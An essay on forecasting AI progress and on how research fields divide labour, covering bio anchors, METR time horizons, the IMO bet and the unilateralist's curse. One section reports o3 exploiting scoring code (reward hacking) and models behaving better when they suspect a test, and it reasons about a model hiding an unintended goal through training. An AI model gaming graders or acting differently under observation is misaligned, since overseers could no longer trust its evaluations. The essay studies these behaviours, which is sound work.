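In Yudkowsky's hemlock example, an observer who has seen people die from hemlock and a chemist who knows its chemistry both predict that Socrates will die if he drinks it. They may disagree if he takes a tenth of the usual dose, because only the chemist can work out what a different dose would do. The observer has *black-box evidence*, which shows how a system behaves but not why. Most evidence about AI is of this kind. To forecast systems unlike any they have tested, researchers must decide how far to trust this evidence and how far to trust their own account of what causes the behaviour.

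### Opening the box

A *gears-level model* is one whose parts constrain one another. The term comes from *Gears in understanding*, a 2017 post by someone at the Center for Applied Rationality. Its main example is a closed box with a gear showing at each end. You turn the left gear anticlockwise, and as far as you know the right one could turn either way. Joe looks inside and tells you it will turn clockwise, so you think it probably will.

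Suppose you then look for yourself and see five ordinary gears in a row, each meshing with the next. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so the fifth must turn the same way as the first, and Joe is wrong.

The post's author proposes three tests of whether a model has gears:

- If a prediction fails, how much can you infer? If the fifth gear turns clockwise after all, you have made a specific mistake, such as not noticing that one gear slides along a track instead of turning.
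- Can you imagine the model being right but one part being different? All five gears can't mesh in a row while the third turns clockwise.
- If you forgot one part, could you work it out from the others? You could recover the third gear's direction from the second's.

A pupil who carries the one in 25 + 18 only because the teacher said to would fail the last test. If she forgot the rule, she could not rediscover it.

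Models can have this property to different degrees, and a model that has it can still be false. In the comments, the author admitted to having no precise definition of it.

The author also claims that the logic of the open box is "immune to social pressure", because however many people agree with Joe, either they are wrong or your model is. But you still have to decide which. Suppose you are 95% sure you saw the gears correctly, and think either direction equally likely if you didn't. Your credence in Joe's answer, "clockwise", is then 2.5%. If Joe is right nine times in ten, his report multiplies the odds by nine and raises your credence to about 19%. A second, equally reliable witness who independently agreed with Joe would raise it to about 68%. The author accepts that the more people disagree with you, the better your evidence for your model must be.

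### What a model costs

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019) that models of mechanism take more work to build but are useful in more situations. In a maze, for example, people usually try paths until one works. They could instead look for a long chain of walls with a single gap, since every route from one side to the other has to go through that gap. Knowing the walls helps with any start and finish, but finding them may take as long as solving the maze once. If trial and error takes five minutes per route, and finding the walls takes 20 minutes but cuts each solution to one minute, both methods take 25 minutes for five routes, and finding the walls is faster for any more than that.

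Wentworth also describes an experiment in which groups moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. The groups often found the best settings but hardly improved at predicting how untried settings would perform. If the ramp had changed, they might have had to start again, while someone who had worked out the physics could have reused the same equations.

He calls gears-level knowledge permanent, which is true of rolling wheels but less certain for AI. A model carries over to a new case only if its parts still work the same way, and companies keep changing how they train AI systems.

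Wentworth also warns against ignoring black-box knowledge. Some indigenous South Americans prepared manioc, a starchy root, with slow steps that had no obvious purpose. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without those steps, and people who ate it for years fell ill, because manioc contains cyanide, which the steps had removed. Like the liver treatment in Java, the traditional method worked although nobody understood why.

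### How a good explanation can mislead

A mechanism with ten links, each 95% likely to hold given the ones before it, has only about a 60% chance of holding as a whole. Yet each link adds detail, and people often find more detailed explanations more convincing. Someone who relies on a measured regularity doesn't need any of the links to hold.

People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. One reader of *Gears in understanding* quoted a summary of research by Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people became less confident in their understanding of everyday objects, such as toilets and combination locks, once they had to explain how the objects worked. In three later studies, people who tried to explain how a policy would work also became more moderate about it, but people who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not. A researcher with a theory of how AI systems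 become deceptive could test her understanding by writing out each step instead of listing reasons to believe the conclusion.

Anyone who extends a trend also assumes that whatever produces it will continue, as Yudkowsky pointed out about Moore's law. Alex Lawsen, an adviser at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued on the podcast The Inside View that extending many current curves smoothly soon gives very strange results. He was answering some sceptics who think that expecting things to carry on as normal means expecting nothing strange. But he thought growth curves justified only paying close attention to the next few decades. To predict confidently what would happen in those decades, he would also want a gears-level model.

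### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, combined trends with a claim about mechanism to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She assumed that researchers could build it once they had enough computing power, and estimated how much they would need from several "biological anchors", including the computation a human brain performs and all the computation animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She then projected how quickly the available computing power would grow and got a median date in the 2050s.

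Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He found that Cotra had been roughly right about spending on AI and the falling price of computing. Her biggest mistake was expecting better algorithms to make each unit of computing about 30% more useful every year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she forecast that *effective compute*, the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently it is used, would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

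Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as the best model of 2020. At Cotra's rate, that would take

log(10¹²) / log(3.6) ≈ 22 years,

while at the measured rate it would take about 12. When John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on image classifiers, which in 2019 needed about 44 times less computing than in 2012 to reach the same accuracy. She then reduced this rate, partly because she expected progress to be faster on a narrow benchmark than towards transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. So the worst error came from a trend measured on the wrong kind of task. She had acknowledged spending the least time on this part of the model.

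Yudkowsky criticised the whole method in 2021. He didn't think facts about brains showed how much computing an AI would need, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Alexander, no such shift had happened by early 2026, and progress had mostly stayed smooth and measurable. But Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then, so he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Most forecasters have since moved to earlier dates too, though mainly because existing methods improved faster than she expected.

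### When Go programs left their trend

In September 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about how far to trust smooth trends. Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected AI to improve fairly steadily, as most important technologies have. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

Christiano tried to measure how surprising AlphaGo had been. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was about 3,200 points stronger than the 2012 program he used for comparison, which is 16 years of progress at that rate in about five years. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he estimated that it was about ten years ahead of the trend.

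Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs choose their measures after the fact. Christiano answered that his graph of progress in Go dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He thought AlphaGo's jump had been possible because few people had invested in Go programs, whereas companies invest so heavily in important technologies that they leave few large gains for one team to find. Yudkowsky expected AGI to behave more like a single invention. He said that having 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium that can reproduce doesn't give you even 10% of its impact.

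Christiano also relied on a causal model, because he needed one to explain why the trend had failed for Go but should hold for AI as a whole. He complained that Yudkowsky's model made no predictions they could check before it was too late.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that would be settled early. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six hard problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold and didn't raise it, so Christiano counted his forecast as 16%.

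Yudkowsky had talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which is slightly easier. Christiano later set his own terms on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI would have four and a half hours for each day's problems and get no partial credit, and its makers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems. The time limit mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard but took up to three days on some problems, as *AI achieves silver medal standard* notes.

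In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results. Both systems solved the first five of the six problems within the time limit, but not the sixth. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. So the event he had given an 8% chance happened, and the one he had given 4% did not.

Yudkowsky did better, but both had thought gold unlikely. His Brier score was 0.84², or about 0.71, and Christiano's was 0.92², or about 0.85. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted their views equally might now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. Christiano thought that was too large an update from a question neither had studied carefully.

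The result also doesn't show whether forecasts based on mechanisms are better than those based on trends. Christiano had said in advance that there was practically no trend to extrapolate, and he relied on his sense of how hard the problems were. He first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his probability within a week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, without seeing any new AI progress.

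He had a fairly detailed idea of how an AI might win. He expected a traditional theorem-proving program to do well on geometry and inequalities in a lucky year, and thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard problems in combinatorics. The 2024 silver medal fitted this quite well, but the 2025 golds came from language models writing proofs in ordinary English. Yudkowsky did not say how an AI would win, so his better score is weak evidence for his model of AI.

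### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements are a much better test of extrapolation. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, they estimated the length of task, measured by how long it took people, that the model could complete half the time. Among leading models, this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They thought models had improved mainly by becoming more reliable, reasoning better and using tools, but they didn't derive the doubling time from these improvements.

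In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates from 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time now depended heavily on which years one counted. The last column of the table shows what each rate implies a year after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. (METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to about a quarter.)

| Models included | Doubling time | Implied horizon a year later |
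|---|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The choice of tasks also matters. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days.

Cotra, who now works at METR, used this trend to forecast 2026. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

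The 12-hour estimate alone couldn't justify that change. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over that period, the slowest rate in the table implies a rise to 7 hours and the fastest to nearly 10, both within METR's 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents had written programs, such as a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months. Her past errors had gone in both directions. When Planned Obsolescence scored her forecasts for 2025, she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

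### When the tasks ran out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set of tasks as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but reported only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, because METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its present tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

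*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of leaving models above 16 hours out of the fitted trend. That is sensible, since their values are so uncertain, but it means the newest models can't be used to check whether the trend has sped up or slowed down.

Two causal models fit the trend up to 2025 but predict different changes after it. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and can't keep doing so once that share is large. Cotra passes on a colleague's suggestion that growth should speed up instead. A one-hour repair is hard to divide among several people, but a six-month project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, so an AI that could reliably do two weeks' work might manage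 a project of almost any length.

A simple mechanism can also answer questions that the headline number doesn't. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If so, a model with a 50% horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

0.5^(*t*/*h*).

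A model with a 50% horizon of *h* should then have an 80% horizon of about a third of *h*. In METR's data it was about a quarter, which is fairly close. The same formula implies that a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could do tasks of only about ten minutes with 99% reliability. The 99% horizon matters more to someone who wants to give AI agents unsupervised work, but METR has too few tasks, and they vary too much, to measure that horizon directly.

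The trend correctly suggested that AI models would soon handle much longer software tasks, and anyone who dismissed it in early 2025 for lacking a theory would have been badly surprised. But it didn't indicate when the pace would change. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time a person needs for a task is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, though the relationship bends for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. A long time horizon doesn't show what a model will try to do with its abilities.

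### Does training produce goals its developers did not intend?

One can approach this question by reasoning from how training works. Developers give a model tasks, score its attempts and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose an honest model solves 700 of 1,000 tasks and admits that it failed the other 300. Another model solves the same 700, fakes the rest and fools the grader on 100 of them. It scores 800, so training will tend to produce models like it, even if every developer would prefer the honest one.

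The argument is more worrying for a model that understands its situation. Such a model could have an unintended goal and still behave perfectly during training, because it expects the developers to change it if it behaves badly. It would get the same score as a model with the intended goal, so the developers couldn't use the score to tell them apart.

An AI can have a good training record and still have a bad goal, but that doesn't tell us how often training leads to one. Counting possible goals doesn't tell us either, even though, as some people point out, far more of them are unintended than intended. Far more of the possible settings of a neural network leave it unable to write a sentence than able to, and training still finds settings that work. To get a probability, a researcher would need to know which goals training finds most easily, and nobody has a well-tested model of that.

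The other approach is to count what models do. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, or about 30%. On a larger set of software tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 attempts, or 0.7%. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. This fits the argument from training, since a model that can see how the grader works has more ways to exploit it.

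The difference also shows how much measured rates of cheating depend on the test. When METR revised its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1*, it changed or removed some of them, partly because they were easy for models to cheat on. Such changes can lower the measured rate without making any model more honest. Cheating also doesn't prove that a model has a lasting goal of getting high scores, because the model may only have learned some tricks that worked.

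In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used scenarios designed to elicit covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% after training meant to prevent them. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that models misbehaved less when they thought they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

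How much a clean record is worth depends on the mechanism. Suppose a developer starts with a 30% credence that a new model has a dangerous unintended goal, and it then passes 300 independent tests. If a model with such a goal would give itself away in 1% of tests, it would have only a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, chance of passing them all. The developer's credence should fall to

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) ≈ 2%.

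If such a model could recognise every test and behave well in it, the developer's credence should stay at 30% even after a million tests.

For systems similar to today's, the measured rates of misbehaviour are the better guide, because the argument from training provides no numbers. For much more capable systems, that argument gives developers good reason to expect cheating wherever a model can fool the grader, and to trust good behaviour less as models get better at recognising tests. Neither the argument nor a low rate of misbehaviour in today's models supports a confident prediction about whether those systems will have dangerous goals.

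## Whether a research field gains when its members act on their own models

Researchers who trust different models of AI will choose different projects, and many of those projects will turn out to be bad choices. The field may still learn more than it would if everyone deferred to the researcher with the best judgment.

The simplest case of this is a five-player logic team. In Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, each player works alone on a problem with two possible answers, then votes, and the majority's answer counts as the team's. Violet is right 90% of the time and the other four 75%, and their errors are independent. Suppose everyone votes for her own answer. When Violet is right, the team needs at least two of the other four to be right as well, which happens 94.9% of the time. When she is wrong, it needs at least three of them, which happens 73.8% of the time. The team's accuracy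 is therefore

0.9 × 0.949 + 0.1 × 0.738 ≈ 0.928.

If everyone copies Violet instead, the team is right only as often as she is, or 90% of the time.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result behind this in 1785. If voters choose between two answers, each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. When each voter is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time with three voters, 90% with five, which matches Violet, and 97% with eleven.

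### Should Ash copy Violet?

Ash, one of the weaker players, controls only her own vote. Suppose she gets "yes" and then sees that Violet got "no". Ash's vote matters only if the other four split evenly, with Violet and one teammate voting "no" and two teammates voting "yes". An ordinary player is right three times as often as she is wrong, so her answer multiplies the odds in its favor by 3. Violet's multiplies them by 9. Counting Ash's own answer, the evidence for "yes" is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the evidence for "no" is 9 × 3 = 27.

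The two answers are then equally likely, so the team is right 92.8% of the time whether or not Ash copies Violet. *Six Roles for Inclination* nonetheless recommends that Ash vote for her own answer at these numbers. If Ash and a second player both copy Violet, Violet controls three of the five votes and the team's accuracy falls to 90%.

The recommendation does hold if Violet is slightly less reliable. If she is right 85% of the time, the team is right 91.8% of the time when Ash votes for her own answer and 90% when Ash copies Violet. If Violet is right 95% of the time, Ash should copy her, because that raises the team's accuracy from 93.9% to 95.6%.

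These gains disappear when people make the same mistakes. Suppose Violet is again right 90% of the time, but fails only on advanced problems that her four teammates also find hard. Each teammate is still right 75% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on the problems Violet gets wrong. If everyone votes for their own answer, the team scores 89.8%, slightly less than the 90% it would score by copying Violet. If all four teammates always fail when she does, voting scores 88.5%, so they should copy her.

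### Twenty chemists and two methods

Researchers have to decide who works on what, though they seldom vote on which theory is true. The usual argument for variety in research depends on diminishing returns, and it applies even if everyone agrees.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so everyone uses them. Only model-building would have succeeded, so they never find the structure.

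Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, suggested that the chance of success with *n* people might be

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the chance with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly effort pays off. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2 for both methods, and *p* is 60% for X-rays and 30% for model-building. Assume also, as Kitcher does, that at most one method can work. The chance that somebody finds the structure depends on how the chemists divide themselves:

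| How they choose | X-rays | Models | Chance of success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone uses the likelier method | 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| A planner assigns them | 12 | 8 | 78.5% |

The twentieth chemist to use X-rays adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the field's chance of success, but she would add more than five points if she were the first to build models. She won't notice this difference if she only asks which method is more promising.

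Kitcher found that selfish chemists might do better. Suppose the prize goes to one of the chemists using the successful method, each of whom is equally likely to win it. When all 20 use X-rays, each has about a 3% chance of the prize, while a chemist who switches to model-building has a 5.4% chance because no one else is using that method. Others follow her until switching no longer improves a chemist's chances, which happens when five are building models.

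Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that the rule directs effort to where it benefits society most, as long as a second success adds little to the first. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that this defence assumes findings replicate reliably. If they often don't, a second team that checks the first result may do some of the most useful work, but the rule gives it little reward.

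The best split also depends on how many people there are. With the same figures but only four chemists, all of them should use X-rays, and splitting is better only once there are five. If a method needs a critical mass of people before it makes any progress, one person who switches to it alone may achieve nothing. Kitcher proposes that the head of a laboratory move the whole group at once, so he thinks a little local autocracy can make science more flexible.

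### Knowing what everyone else is doing

Kitcher's prize-seekers need to know how many people are using each method and how likely each method is to work. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, doubted that real scientists know either. They simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easy project and a hard one that offered the same reward for success. The easy project needed fewer people to reach its best chance of success, so most of the 500 should have worked on the hard one.

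They did so when each scientist could see what everyone else was doing. But Muldoon and Weisberg let each scientist see only nearby colleagues. When scientists could see about 37% of the field, most chose the easy project, and when they could see less than about an eighth of it, all of them did. Each saw only a few people on the easy project and concluded that it still needed more people.

Disagreement about how easy the projects were did less damage. It put between 1% and 12% of the 500 scientists on the wrong project, depending on how widely their opinions varied and how much the projects differed. In a group of 50, about 17% were on the wrong project even when opinions varied little.

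This suggests that, without a coordinator, a field can gain from people following their own impressions when those impressions differ. Twenty well-informed chemists who agree about everything can reach a 78.5% chance of success if somebody coordinates them. Without a coordinator, and without knowing what the others are doing, they will all use X-rays and have a 58.9% chance. Now suppose that X-rays look better to 14 of them and model-building to six. If each follows her own impression, their chance is 77.3%, even though nobody has counted how many are using each method. But their impressions may not divide this well. If all 20 learned chemistry from the same teacher, they might all prefer X-rays, and their chance would again be 58.9%.

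People also differ in what they are good at. A researcher who finds theory more promising but is much better at running experiments may do more good by running them, especially if a good theorist is willing to work on the theory. Researchers who follow their own impressions of which project matters most ignore these differences in skill.

### Can researchers share results too quickly?

Differences of opinion help a field, but Zollman (2007) used simulations in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* to show how a group can lose them too early.

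One way to describe the simulations is to imagine clinicians who have an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every clinician prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better, then updates her credence using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. The new drug is better, but the group learns about it only when someone prescribes it. If everyone shares results with everyone, one unlucky run can persuade the whole group to go back to the old drug, and they will get no further evidence to correct the mistake.

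Suppose instead that the clinicians form a ring, and each hears only from her two neighbours. An unlucky run of results then reaches fewer people at once. Somebody is more likely to keep prescribing the new drug long enough to find that it works, and her neighbours can learn from her. Kevin Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were more often right in the end, but took longer to agree.

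The new drug in these simulations worked 50.1% of the time. In a trial of 1,000 patients, it would appear worse than the old one nearly half the time. If it worked 55% of the time, it would appear worse in fewer than one trial in a thousand, so bad luck would be unlikely to mislead a group.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how much the result depended on such choices. They varied the new drug's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000 and the size of the group from 4 to 100. Fewer connections helped only when the group was small, each round produced little data and the two drugs were almost equally good. Otherwise, limiting communication just slowed everyone down. Zollman (2025) is similarly cautious, concluding from the wider research that there is no simple relationship between a network's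 structure and what its members come to believe.

Alignment has some features of the difficult case, since the field is fairly small and its experiments often have ambiguous results. But in the simulations, every result bears directly on the question, so clinicians who are patient will usually find the answer. Alignment researchers have little direct evidence to share or withhold about whether far more capable systems would deceive people. Taking longer to agree is also a bigger problem in a field where many people think they have only a few years.

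Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found a second way to preserve variety, by giving the scientists initial beliefs so extreme that early results barely change them. Either method worked by itself, but combining them kept the scientists disagreeing indefinitely. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that whatever keeps a community diverse can also stop it from agreeing promptly on a theory that works.

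### Mavericks and followers

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) modeled scientists whose strategies depend on which approaches others have already taken. They represented possible approaches to a topic as points on a landscape, where height represents the significance of the findings. Scientists begin without a map and learn a point's height only by going there. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have taken, while "mavericks" avoid them.

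A population of followers did worse than scientists who ignored each other, and a population of mavericks did far better than both. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive, presumably because the mavericks led them to new areas worth exploring.

These results have not held up well. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argued that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and attributed the original case for dividing labour to errors. Mavericks may do well on a smooth landscape with a few hills, but avoiding other people's approaches is a poor policy when the best approach is close to one a colleague has just tried. Nobody knows what the landscape of alignment research looks like, so the simulations can't show how many mavericks the field needs.

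### Working on a theory without believing it

In Kitcher's example, the eight chemists who build models can all believe that X-rays are more likely to work. He makes the same point with a real case from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology benefited, even if the evidence then available favoured the other side. Du Toit advocated the theory, but the benefit came from his work on it, and a sceptic who did the same work would have been just as useful.

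The philosopher Will Fleisher calls the attitude such a sceptic needs *endorsement*. According to *Six Roles for Inclination*, endorsing a theory in Fleisher's sense roughly means committing yourself to act as if it were true, for the good of the enterprise you belong to. You don't have to believe the theory. An alignment researcher could therefore spend three years on an approach she gives a 20% chance of success, defend it at conferences, and tell anyone who asks that her credence is 20%.

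Kitcher had considered this distinction and thought it solved less than it seems to. A lone scientist who only wants to reach true conclusions has no reason to pursue a theory she thinks is probably false. She has a reason only when other people are already working on the likelier theory and she cares what the whole group discovers. So before endorsing an approach, a researcher needs some idea of how many people are working on it, and Muldoon and Weisberg's scientists lacked that information.

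Endorsement would also help Zollman's clinicians, who abandon the better drug because each always prescribes what she currently believes is best. If a few agreed in advance to test the new drug for a fixed number of rounds, as in a clinical trial, the clinicians would keep getting evidence about it, even if everyone shared every result and nobody was dogmatic. The period must be fixed because a researcher who endorsed an approach forever would cause the endless disagreement that Zollman found.

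It may be hard to work well on something you doubt. Barnett compares philosophers with competitive debaters, who can argue for whichever side they are assigned. He thinks many philosophers work more energetically and creatively when defending views that seem right to them. He therefore suggests they defend their inclinations, as he does on Newcomb's problem.

Endorsement and Barnett's proposal usually lead to different people doing the unpopular work. A coordinator can ask anyone to endorse an approach, but can't make it seem right to them. Shah's newcomer Bob did better on the project he understood, so a field that wants someone to pursue a neglected approach should first look for a person who already finds it plausible. If there isn't one, a sceptic who is willing to learn the approach is better than nobody.

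### How varied is alignment research?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that concentrates its research in a few small clusters instead of spreading it widely. Much of the article explains why the field's members might make the same mistakes. A small group of donors linked to effective altruism funds many of the independent organisations and training programmes such as MATS and ARENA, through which many newcomers enter the field. Researchers move between these organisations and the AI companies. Many live in or near Berkeley, San Francisco or London, and their colleagues are often also their friends, housemates or partners.

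The article's main example of a cluster is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the mechanisms inside it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in the subject misguided and attributed the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers connected with them. Some researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers rediscover methods their field already had. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the demand for supervisors had drawn some of these researchers into the subject. By the time the article appeared, Google DeepMind was withdrawing from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability.

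If Hendrycks is right, many people adopted the same impression from a few influential sources, just as the 20 chemists with one teacher all end up using X-rays. But a large cluster isn't necessarily a mistake, since even in the chemists' best division, 12 of the 20 use the likelier method. To show that interpretability has too many people, a critic would have to show that the next researcher would achieve more elsewhere.

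Transformer relies on interviews and examples and doesn't count how many people work on each approach. Coefficient Giving's large share of the funding doesn't show that the work is narrow either, because one funder can support a wide range of approaches. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder it describes, is also its own main funder.

A dominant funder can also see who is working on what, which individual researchers can't. Muldoon and Weisberg's scientists went wrong because they lacked this information. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science help determine how researchers divide their work. In alignment, a funder could publish how many full-time researchers it supports on each approach. Someone deciding what to work on could then estimate where one more person would add most, even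 if she disagreed with the funder about which approaches were promising.

Adding people won't necessarily add independent judgments. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now almost as selective as Harvard. If the same mentors choose and train the newcomers, the field may gain many more voters who fail on the same problems as Violet. Some critics worry that this has already happened in research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers. According to a paper quoted in Transformer, most of that research comes from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very advanced AI soon and may over-interpret what they find. The paper compares this with research from about 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language, where enthusiasm led scientists to read too much into the animals' behaviour.

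The insularity has had benefits. For years, most academics considered alignment a fringe subject. A group that paid less attention to them could keep working on it, much as a few geologists kept defending continental drift. Sharing work through close contacts is also faster than publishing it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers a very long time in AI.

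But the field's members now have many connections to each other and few to outsiders. In Zollman's simulations, separate groups help because they reach different conclusions for a while and then learn from each other. David Krueger, an AI professor, has listed the reasons alignment researchers give him for not publishing at ordinary machine learning conferences. One is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Researchers who feel this way quickly come to agree with each other, and outsiders rarely correct them.

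### When one person can act for everyone

A researcher who pursues an unpopular theory and turns out to be wrong mostly wastes her own time and grant money. Some other decisions would affect everyone. For example, she might discover a way to detect deception in AI models that would also show developers how to train models to avoid detection. She would then have to decide whether to publish it, knowing that publication can't be undone.

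Suppose that publishing it would in fact do one unit of harm on balance. Five researchers know the method, and each honestly estimates its value. Their errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. Each then has about a 16% chance of thinking that publication would do good. If any one of them can publish alone, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 58%.

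With 20 researchers, the chance that at least one mistakenly acts would be 97%. If five researchers vote and follow the majority, the chance of a mistaken action is about 3%. They have the same information and good intentions whether they vote or act alone, but when they act alone, whoever most overestimates the action's value determines whether it happens.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. They proposed a principle of conformity, which would discourage people in such situations from acting on their own judgment alone. The principle doesn't require anyone to give up her impression. Players in the logic team can vote for their own answers because the team combines the votes before acting, and the five researchers can do the same.

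A researcher who can't arrange a vote can still ask what the others have concluded. Suppose that before anyone looks at the method, publishing it is equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm. She thinks it would do good, and then learns that the other four think it would do harm. Her own opinion raises the odds by a factor of 0.84/0.16, and each of theirs lowers them by the same factor. The odds that publication would do good are then

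(0.16 / 0.84)³ ≈ 0.007,

so the probability is less than 1%. She should keep the method private, however good the case for publishing still looks to her. If nobody has told her anything, but she knows that all four have had the method for months and none has published it, she has weaker evidence of the same kind.

Shared training weakens both the unilateralist's curse and the protection that voting gives against it. If all five researchers always made the same error, the chance of publication would be 16% whether they voted or acted alone. A closely connected field may therefore be less likely to contain one reckless optimist, but asking colleagues will also protect it less.

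Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If publication would do one unit of *good*, each of the five would have a 16% chance of mistakenly objecting, so the chance that at least one would block it would again be 58%. Researchers who want to avoid rash publication without suppressing useful work would do better to follow the majority of several informed people, including some who learned the subject elsewhere.
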